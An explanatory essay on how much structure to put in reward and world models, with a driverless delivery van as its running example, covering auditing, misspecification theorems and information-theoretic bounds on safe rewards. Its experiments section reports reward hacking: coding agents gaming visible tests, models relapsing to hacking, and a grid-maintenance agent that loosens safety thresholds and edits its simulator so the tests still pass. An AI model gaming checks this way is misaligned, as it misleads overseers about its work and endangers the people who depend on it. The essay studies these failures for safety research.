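# How much structure to specify in reward models and world models, and what this does to auditability and safety

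## What are reward models and world models, and what does it mean to specify more or less structure?

An AI system that chooses its own actions often depends on a reward function and a world model. The reward function scores what happens, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and the system's training or planning pushes that score up. The world model predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. Designers can make either one short or long, and can write it by hand or fit it to data. These choices affect how the system behaves and how easily anyone can tell in advance what it will do.

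The running example is a driverless van that delivers parcels in a town. Its designers could reward it only for arriving early, or they could also take into account a smooth ride for fragile parcels, pedestrian safety, and the damage a loaded van does to a weak road. Its world model could be only a street map, or it could also cover traffic and how slippery the road is.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving scores. The *state* is the situation at one moment. For a self-driving van, it includes the van's position and speed and whether anyone is about to step off the kerb. An *action* is what the van does next, such as braking. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which gives each possible action a probability in each state.

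Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out how reward fits in. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns a number. Add up these numbers over one complete drive, or *trajectory*, written $\tau$, and the sum is the *return*, $G(\tau)$. A policy produces different drives on different days, so its overall score is the return to expect on average:

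$$J(\pi) = E[G(\tau)], \qquad G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

*Optimisation* is the search for the policy $\pi$ with the highest $J$. Many algorithms repeatedly estimate the current policy's score and change the policy to raise that estimate. Nothing in this process checks whether $J$ is the right thing to measure. We therefore distinguish the *true reward*, which is what the designers want, from the *proxy reward*, which is the stand-in they give the system to optimise. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward goes up while the true reward goes down.

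Instead of writing the reward rule by hand, an engineer can train a neural network to supply the reward. Such a network is called a *reward model*. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that a person give feedback on what the system does, that the network learn to predict this feedback, and that its output serve as the reward. They argue that nearly any valuable work at a computer fits this scheme, with keystrokes and mouse movements as the actions.

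World models are harder to define. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives a simple definition, a description of how the world changes over time and how actions influence what comes next. But the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build it. The team defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world moves from state to state, made with finite computing resources. Because it is a compression, every world model leaves something out.

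Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define the thing by its use. Given a history $h_t$ of what the system has seen and done, and a candidate sequence of actions, the model gives probabilities for how the relevant aspects of the world, $z$, will develop over the next $H$ steps. In simplified form:

$$p(z_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t, a_{t:t+H-1})$$

Here $z$ can stand for pixels, objects, symbols or only future rewards. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans with a learned model that never reconstructs what a player would see. A world model can also serve as a simulator in which the policy is trained before the van leaves the depot.

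Both descriptions are least reliable under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which engineers trained or tested a system and those it encounters later. For example, a van that learned to drive on dry summer roads will later have to drive in winter. Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) mention in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, in which case a good early safety record is no longer good evidence that the vehicles are safe.

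The reward and the world model also limit one another. If the van plans by predicting outcomes and scoring them, a penalty for road damage has no effect unless the world model predicts road damage. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues more generally that a planner can report no violations and still be unsafe, because the model omits the event that mattered. It uses the term "decision-critical fidelity" for preserving the distinctions and uncertainties that could change whether a plan is admissible, how it ranks against other plans or how much safety margin it has. The van's model therefore needs to include ice on the road but can omit the colour of the front doors.

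### Four choices that people run together

Designers can make a model simpler or more detailed in at least four different ways.

*Scope* is the set of factors that the model includes. Engineers often predict a car's motion by treating it as a bicycle, with the left and right wheels merged. *BayesRace* (2020) describes two versions of this model. The kinematic version ignores tyre slip and needs only the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear wheels, which are easy to measure. The dynamic version includes slip, but it needs tyre, drivetrain and friction parameters that take several tests to identify.

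*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) reports that the kinematic version is good enough as long as sideways acceleration stays below $0.5\mu g$, half of what friction allows, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. With round friction coefficients of 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.2 for snow, the kinematic model holds on a bend with a 20-metre radius up to about 32 km/h in the dry and 16 km/h in snow. A van whose world model omits friction cannot work out which limit applies, even though friction determines whether omitting it is safe.

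*Resolution* is how finely the model distinguishes the values of a factor. Robinson (2025), in *Tutorial*, a guide to conceptual modelling for people who build simulations, similarly separates what to model (scope) from how much detail to model it in. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest driving rewards subtract one fixed amount for any collision, so a slow scrape gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead uses a penalty of $-1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed at impact in metres per second. That subtracts 1,500 points at 1 m/s and 36,500 at 6 m/s, the vehicle's maximum speed. Both kinds of reward cover collisions, but the second has higher resolution because it distinguishes them by speed.

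*Form* is whether a person can read the model. The reward in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) is a sum of terms for efficiency, comfort, risk and collision, and someone who knows school algebra can follow it. A neural network could compute the same numbers from the same inputs yet be unreadable.

*Origin* is whether people wrote the model or a machine learned it. People probably confuse origin with form because the two tend to go together, but there are exceptions in both directions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe language models that write world models as probabilistic programs, which a human can then inspect. A hand-written simulator, meanwhile, can grow until nobody has read all of it.

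Here are some rewards that the van's designers might choose.

| Reward for the van | Scope | Resolution | Form | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point if the parcel is on time | Arrival only | Two values | Readable | Written |
| Neural network that predicts customer ratings from arrival time alone | Arrival only | Fine | Unreadable | Learned |
| Weighted sum of arrival time, jolts, distance to pedestrians and road wear | Four factors | Fine | Readable | Written |
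| The same sum, with weights that an algorithm fits to customer ratings | Four factors | Fine | Readable | Learned |
| "Good", "acceptable" or "bad" on each of the four factors | Four factors | Three values each | Readable | Written |
| Neural network that predicts ratings from video of the whole drive | Wide, but hard to establish | Fine | Unreadable | Learned |

A big learned model can still be narrow. The network that receives only the arrival time could have a billion parameters and be unable to penalise the van for frightening a cyclist.

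The Waymo World Model, announced by the driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026), is a clear current example of a learned world model with wide scope. It is a simulator built on Genie 3, a general video-trained model from Google DeepMind. It generates camera and lidar data for scenes that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado or an elephant. Engineers can steer the simulation with text prompts, driving inputs and road layouts, but they can't look up the assumptions built into the model, such as what an elephant will do when a car approaches.

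### Rewards and safety specifications

A *safety specification* is a property that a system must satisfy, for instance that the van never enters a pedestrian crossing while someone is on it. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that it must be possible, at least in principle, to satisfy a specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise ends. A reward need not have an upper limit. If the designers instead subtract 50 points from the reward for each intrusion into an occupied crossing, the reward for saving enough time can outweigh the penalty.

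Rewards and specifications overlap somewhat. On their account, a reward with a maximum is a special case of a specification, and a specification can be probabilistic, such as a cap on the chance of a collision per trip. Specifications can also express things that rewards typically cannot, including some conditions about what would have happened otherwise. But a van that never leaves the depot satisfies the rule about crossings without delivering any parcels, so its designers will still want a reward or some other statement of the task.

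Some specifications need no world model. An engineer can check "Never command a speed above 30 km/h" against the van's software, because the rule concerns only the van's own outputs. "Never hit a pedestrian" concerns what those outputs cause, so checking it in advance requires a model of how vans and pedestrians move. The model doesn't have to be complete, and Dalrymple and colleagues say the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate.

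### Auditing by reading and auditing by testing

To *audit* a reward model or world model is to check whether it matches what its designers intend. One way to do this is to read its terms and look for any that are missing, count something twice or reward the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues did this for 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them, the reward included not only measures of whether the drive went well but also hints about how to drive, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Such a hint can reward the wrong behavior when there is an obstacle in the middle of the lane.

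Reading a formula can also catch small mistakes. The comfort term in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, as printed, keeps the sign of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and of the steering angle. With fixed weights, a sharp turn would therefore lower the score in one direction and raise it in the other. The code presumably uses absolute values, but an auditor can only raise the question because the formula is written out.

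An auditor can test a model by feeding in cases and looking at the numbers that come out, even if the model itself is unreadable. Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate the totals, seven gave the crash the higher score.

Their next test was about how much crash risk a reward allows. Suppose the van earns 100 points for a completed delivery, earns 0 for staying parked and loses 900 for a crash. If it completes the delivery with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, setting out and staying parked have equal expected scores when $100p - 900(1-p) = 0$, so $p = 0.9$. Even though the crash penalty is nine times the delivery reward, the van scores higher on average by setting out whenever fewer than one trip in ten would end in a crash.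 Lowering that threshold to one crash in 100,000 trips would take a penalty of about ten million points. Under all nine published rewards they tested, the acceptable crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine rewards was for a racing game.

Testing can miss problems that appear only in cases the testers didn't try. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. What testers find also depends on their resources. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three resources and found that an auditor can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of another. They also found that some access to the model's workings matters, with diminishing returns, and that it matters more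 for detecting lies and manipulation than for traditional fairness audits.

With either kind of audit, a sound reward does not guarantee a sound agent, because what a system learns to pursue only approximates its reward, and the two can diverge in new situations. The essay *Reward Function Design* compares this to the way many people avoid an addictive drug because they foresee how rewarding it would be.

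### The trade-off

If designers leave a factor out of the reward, the optimiser will sacrifice it for any gain elsewhere. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications on driving whose rewards omit comfort entirely. Such a reward doesn't penalise a van for the discomfort of hard braking at every junction. Adding the factor fixes this, but someone then has to measure it and justify its weight against all the others, and the auditor has more to check. In a world model, extra detail requires data. Robinson points out that where the data don't exist, modellers fill in with assumptions, and past some point the bigger model can become less accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that for anything as complicated as human behaviour, there may be a fundamental trade-off between how well people can interpret a model and how well it predicts.

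Researchers have proposed several approaches to deciding how much structure to specify, and not all of them are compatible. One is to keep the model small enough to check. Robinson advises building the simplest model that can meet its objectives. Another is to cover everything that matters, with designers adding any missing factor that an audit finds. Leike and colleagues would have the machine learn the detail from human feedback. They argue that some intentions may have no precise formula and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. The last approach is to accept gaps and make the system cautious about them. For example, the van's world model might list everything a pedestrian could plausibly do, without assigning probabilities, and the designers would accept only plans that are safe in every listed case.

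## What goes wrong when a reward leaves out something that matters?

Leaving a factor out of a reward does harm only when that factor competes with something the reward includes. For example, a van rewarded only for speed will wear out a weak road if driving faster causes more wear. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this competition mathematically and worked out when an omission can do unlimited harm.

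### A world with a limited budget

In this model, a person values $L$ factors, and a state of the world $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ lists the amount of each. The true value $U(s)$ increases with every factor. The world can't supply unlimited amounts of everything, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every factor. Each factor $i$ has a floor $b_i$ that it can't fall below.

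The person cannot write down all $L$ factors, so they give a robot a proxy that includes only $J < L$ of them. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the budget allows, or keeps raising it forever if it has no maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing more about how the robot works.

Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned factor ends up at its floor. For the proof, suppose that some unmentioned factor $k$ is above its floor in the final state. The robot could lower $k$ slightly and spend the freed budget on a mentioned factor $j$. The new state is possible, and its proxy score is higher because $j$ went up and the proxy ignores $k$. So the process had not settled, which contradicts the assumption.

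This argument does not depend on how much the person cares about $k$. The robot will give up a large amount of $k$ for a tiny gain in $j$. But Theorem 1 does not show that the person ends up worse off, because the floor might be tolerable and the gains elsewhere might outweigh the loss.

### A recommender with four factors

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

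Suppose that every floor is zero and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. If the optimiser raises the two mentioned factors together and lowers the other two together, it passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 (start) | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
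| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 (end) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy also raises true value. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13, so a small loss of diversity allows a larger gain in revenue. Past (5, 5, 5, 5), users lose more from each further trade than they gain. The last stretch is the worst, since the proxy rises by only 1% while true value falls by almost 12%. Designers who watched only the proxy would see it level off and would miss the loss.

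With these numbers, a proxy that weights its $J$ factors equally ends at a true value of $10\sqrt{J}$, which is 10 for one factor, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. The true value started at 16, so a proxy that omits only one factor still leaves people better off, though it misses the best state.

### When the loss has no limit

The floors at zero limit the damage in that example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers worlds in which things can get much worse. It requires that, for every level $u$, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ is *compact*. This means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

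If this condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits a factor eventually pushes true value to or below any given level, however bad, provided that the omitted factor's floor is low enough. The theorem also shows that this outcome is not guaranteed if the condition fails.

Two small cases show why the condition matters. Let $x$ be delivery speed and $y$ the state of the road. The budget is $x + y \le 0$, the starting point is (0, 0), and the proxy includes only $x$.

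- If true value is $x + y$, every loss of road buys an equal gain in speed. True value stays at 0 however far the van goes, as long as it wastes nothing. The possible states worth at least $-1$ form an endless strip, so the condition fails.
- If true value is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, each further gain is worth less and each further loss hurts more. True value starts at $-2$. If the road's floor is $-3$, it ends at about $-20$, and if the floor is $-10$, it ends at about $-22{,}000$.

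Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture the difference in a quantity they call *sensitivity*, the change in true value per unit of budget spent on a factor:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

They prove that the compactness condition holds if, as a factor grows, sensitivity falls towards zero without ever rising. The proof assumes that value and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per factor, and that an extra unit always costs at least some fixed positive amount. Diminishing returns and rising costs can each make sensitivity shrink, and both are common, so the theorem's conditions aren't unusual.

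But the model excludes several things that might save the van's designers. It assumes that every factor competes with every other at the margin, when in reality some move together. Hard braking, for example, both jolts the parcels and wears the tyres, so a reward that penalises jolts gives the tyres some protection. The model also assumes that the robot optimises all the way. A recommender whose training happened to stop at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have served its users as well as possible, and Theorem 2 gives no estimate of when the decline begins. Finally, some factors can't fall that low, since a road can't get worse than impassable. The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, such as revising the proxy along the way, also work by changing the model's assumptions.

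The model understates what can go wrong, because its proxy measures the factors it includes without error. A real recommender would have to estimate the quality of engagement from clicks or surveys, and those estimates could be wrong.

### When can one reward stand in for another?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dispense with budgets and floors. They compare two rewards by how they rank policies. A pair of rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, with expected scores $J_1$ and $J_2$, is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

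$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of rewards is *hackable* if some change of policy raises one score and lowers the other, and *unhackable* if no such change exists. Ties don't count as disagreements, so a pair can be unhackable even if one reward scores two policies differently and the other scores them equally.

*Simplification* is a stricter condition. $R_2$ simplifies $R_1$ if it never reverses a ranking, keeps all of $R_1$'s ties and adds at least one new tie. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same score, so it can't be hacked but is also useless for training.

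The running example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's reward is the total value of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | What the proxy loses | Pair in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | The kitchen | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The bedroom and kitchen | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
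| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Differences between rooms | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Differences between rooms | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

Leaving out only the kitchen is harmless by this definition, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true rewards are 1 and 2.

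The same thing can happen when the proxy covers every room but values them coarsely. If the kitchen is worth 2, the flat proxy (1, 1, 1) is a simplification, because the eight possible sets of rooms all have different true values and the proxy only creates ties between neighbours in the true ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

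This makes it hard to audit a reward by reading it. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is safe in one house and hackable in the other, and the difference depends on a number that isn't in the proxy. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that an omission is fine if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing mentioned, but they found no simple rule that covers all cases. In general, someone has to compare sets of rooms, and the number of sets grows from 8 for three rooms to over a million for twenty.

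A pair ranked in the wrong order also does no damage unless the robot has to choose between the two. With a big enough battery, the robot can clean the whole house and get the top score on both rewards. The omission does damage when the battery lasts only long enough to clean either the attic or the other two rooms. This limit plays the same role as the budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

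### Why chance removes the harmless cases

So far, the robot has always either cleaned a room or left it alone. If its policy can also be *stochastic*, leaving some choices to chance, both of the proxies that were harmless before become hackable.

The proxy that omits only the kitchen can rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The first averages 0.5 on both rewards, while the second averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The flat proxy for the house with a kitchen worth 2 fails in the same way. Cleaning the attic every day scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen nine days in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward.

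Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. Any useful simplification of a reward is therefore hackable in this setting.

The cause is that a policy's score is linear in its *visit counts*, $F^\pi(s,a)$, which record how often the policy can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits usually counting for less:

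$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

Each policy corresponds to a point in the space of visit counts. The points that tie with $\pi$ under $R_1$ form a flat surface through $\pi$, and so do the points that tie with it under $R_2$. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at an angle, and between them is a wedge of points that score higher than $\pi$ under $R_1$ and lower under $R_2$. If policies exist in every direction around $\pi$, some policy lies in that wedge, and the pair of rewards is hackable. There is no wedge only if the two surfaces coincide. Because the scores are linear, each reward's surfaces have the same tilt everywhere, so if the surfaces coincide at $\pi$, the two rewards agree on all ties. They must then rank everything in the same order or in exactly the opposite order, and the opposite order is hackable.

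If the cleaning robot cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, the proxy, which omits the kitchen, rises by 0.1 while the true reward falls by 0.1. This change is therefore in the wedge.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds without bad or erratic policies, which one might want to ignore because training won't end with them. It holds if the only policies allowed are those whose proxy score is within some small distance of the best, or those that choose one action almost all the time. The proof only requires that the allowed set contain some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it, and both sets do.

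Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward designed for one narrow task is always hackable when measured against people's broader values. Designers therefore have to either encode those values in the reward too, which raises the question of how much information that would take, or limit the policies or the optimisation. The researchers suggest treating a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting, which people should then validate before they deploy it.

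### A short list of policies

If the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the eight fixed cleaning plans, then according to Skalse and colleagues there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. The policies' scores change continuously, so two policies must tie before they can swap places. The proof stops at the first new tie, where the reward differs from the true one but has not yet reversed the order of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order or the reverse, with no ranking in between.

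A simplification is harder to find because it has to keep all the existing ties. One always exists if no two policies on the list tie under the true reward. Otherwise there may be none, and even when one exists, it may add few new ties. For example, a world with two states and two actions has only four deterministic policies, and Skalse and colleagues found that any reward that ties three of them also ties the fourth.

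These results are less helpful in practice than they sound, because the proof starts from the true reward, which designers don't have. It shows that a safe proxy exists but gives them no way to recognise it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable if planning with it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. Like reward hacking, exploitability is almost unavoidable on large sets of policies. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy are not enough to guarantee an unexploitable world model, because a policy's score is linear in the reward but not in the probabilities of what happens next. For example, if a van's model slightly underestimates the chance of a skid, the error changes the van's predicted position at every later moment.

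### How much does the strict definition prove?

"Unhackable" is a very demanding standard. A proxy reward fails it by ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if their true values barely differ. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

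Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from how designers come up with proxies. They study a simulated road on which a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is to minimise total commute time, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because the two go together when people drive normally. So they require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations that some *base policy* produces, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking then means that the policy with the best proxy score does worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition in one line:

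$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

In the recommender example, the starting state gives a baseline of 16. By this threshold, the two-factor proxy is hacked because it ends at 14.1, while the three-factor proxy passes because it ends at 17.3. That seems closer to what designers worry about. But the result depends on the baseline, and almost any proxy will pass if the baseline is bad enough.

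Whether an error in the reward matters also depends on how the system learns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly shifts probability towards outputs whose reward is above the current average. In the paper's simplest case, the score that sets an output's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the output's reward and the average. Suppose the average reward is 0.2. The score of a mediocre answer with reward 0.5 and probability 0.3 grows at a rate of $0.3 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.09$, while that of a perfect answer with reward 1 and probability 0.01 grows at $0.01 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.008$. The mediocre answer's score grows about eleven times as fast, and training can stall around that answer for a very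 long time.

A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can therefore help the model reach the perfect one sooner. Shang and colleagues also show that wrong scores for outputs the model hardly ever produces make almost no difference. They proved this for a simplified kind of policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, and their experiments with real language models support the same conclusion. So leaving something out of the reward, such as credit for partly correct answers, occasionally helps, but predicting when it will help requires knowledge of the starting policy.

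### What happens in experiments

In an early systematic experiment, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments (traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and found reward hacking in five. They chose the flaws themselves, so the result doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail.

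They sorted the flaws into three types. A proxy with a *misweighting* flaw has the right factors but the wrong weights. One with an *ontological* flaw uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time. One with a flaw of *scope*, in their narrower sense of the word, measures the right thing in only part of the relevant area, such as one stretch of road. One of their pandemic proxies simply left out the political cost of restrictions.

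In the traffic case, average speed was a sensible proxy for short commutes, but it failed when the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway. Agents with smaller neural networks merged, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down for it. Average commute time also rose, because the stopped car made no progress.

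Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability by changing network size, action resolution, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one, though there were exceptions, such as an Atari case in which larger networks did no harm. In four of the nine settings, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability and the true reward fell sharply, which they call a phase transition. A designer who tested only smaller agents would have had no warning of this. Some proxies led to hacking even though they correlated positively with the true reward.

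Later work confirms that reward hacking is common but complicates its link with capability. Laidlaw and colleagues found hacking again in traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, and in language models trained on human feedback. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports another threshold in a coding environment, where visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain scale, once direct probes could also detect that the model understood what its evaluator would accept.

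*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents on long tasks. The agents could see one set of tests, which served as the proxy, but not a second set, which checked whether the program really worked. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests, but the weaker models' scores dropped much further.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. In its experiments, small language models solved problems honestly for a while during training, then went back to hacking when honest solutions earned too little reward. On an easier mix of problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct stayed honest, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them correctly, relapsed. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models relapsed sooner.

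Greater capability therefore probably helps an agent both to find loopholes and to earn the reward without them. Which effect is stronger should depend on whether the agent can reach the top proxy score honestly. A correct program passes every visible test, so a strong coding agent has little to gain from cheating. In the traffic simulation, no considerate driver could match the average speed that came from blocking the slip road. Proxies that omit a competing factor are like the traffic case. The recommender's best state for users scores 10 on the two-factor proxy, and a better optimiser will go on to 14.1.

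## How much information would a safe reward have to contain?

Skalse and colleagues left open how much information a reward would need to encode people's broader values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on that amount in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* and conclude that the amount is prohibitive for a sufficiently capable agent. The bound depends on quantities that nobody has measured, and with some plausible values, that much information would fit in an email attachment.

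### The reward as a message

In this model, an agent chooses a policy, which leads to an *outcome* $o$ with a true reward $r^*(o)$ between −1 and 1. An outcome can cover a long period, such as everything that happens on the van's rounds over a year. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards *consequentialist*. Their theorems don't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating human drivers.

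The designers can't write down $r^*$ exactly, so they send the agent a message of $k$ bits, which could be code, instructions or a data set of people's choices. They write it without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent builds a proxy reward $\hat r$ from the message, then learns how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

*Mutual information*, written $I(r^*;\hat r)$, is the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. It is zero if the two have nothing to do with each other. Everything that the proxy contains about the true reward came through the message, and $k$ bits can't carry more than $k$ bits of information, so

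$$k \ge I(r^*;\hat r).$$

A variable-length message can be slightly shorter than this on average, but the difference is negligible for long messages. So if safety requires a lot of mutual information, the designers need a long message, whatever form it takes.

### Catastrophe by comparison with two baselines

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the agent with two baselines. One is the *contemporary value* $V_0$, the best average true reward available to a policy that reflects no knowledge of the world or of the designers' values. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, doing nothing useful or harmful.

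The *primordial value* $\overline V$ is the best average true reward when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. If the same robot were superintelligent and maximised the output of a random network, it would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest and would probably leave little that people care about.

Marklund and colleagues consider worlds where $\overline V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They set a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. A catastrophe is therefore much worse than what a useless agent would produce, and only a competent agent is likely to cause one.

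Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could patch this flaw, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

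### Why the two quantities multiply

Theorem 1 gives the minimum information for an agent whose average true reward reaches the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \times d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \overline V + \tfrac{\overline\sigma}{2}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the worlds that the agent might be in. The baseline term $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The function $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

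$$d(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Marklund and colleagues explain the multiplication with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. This is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into a million bins and opening one bin at random. The agent can bring about only the outcomes in the open bin, and it chooses the one the proxy ranks highest.

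A proxy that contains no information about the true reward picks a safe outcome 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% for one bin takes at least $d(0.5\,\|\,0.01)$ bits:

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33$$

But the designers don't know which bin will open, so the proxy needs a good top choice in nearly every bin. The agent can't use information about one bin to learn about the others, because in the toy case each outcome's safety is independent of the rest. The designers therefore need 2.33 bits for each of the million bins. Marklund and colleagues compare the result to a contingency plan, with a safe fallback for when the preferred outcome is unavailable.

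### Is the amount prohibitive?

The total of 2.33 million bits is roughly 290 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel in plain text. If the designers could communicate only by saying which of two given outcomes is better, at one bit per answer, they would need at least 2.3 million answers, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

The bound gets much bigger if attainability is lower. With the threshold still at 0.5:

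| Baseline term | Best attainability | Lower bound on the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a trillion | One in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

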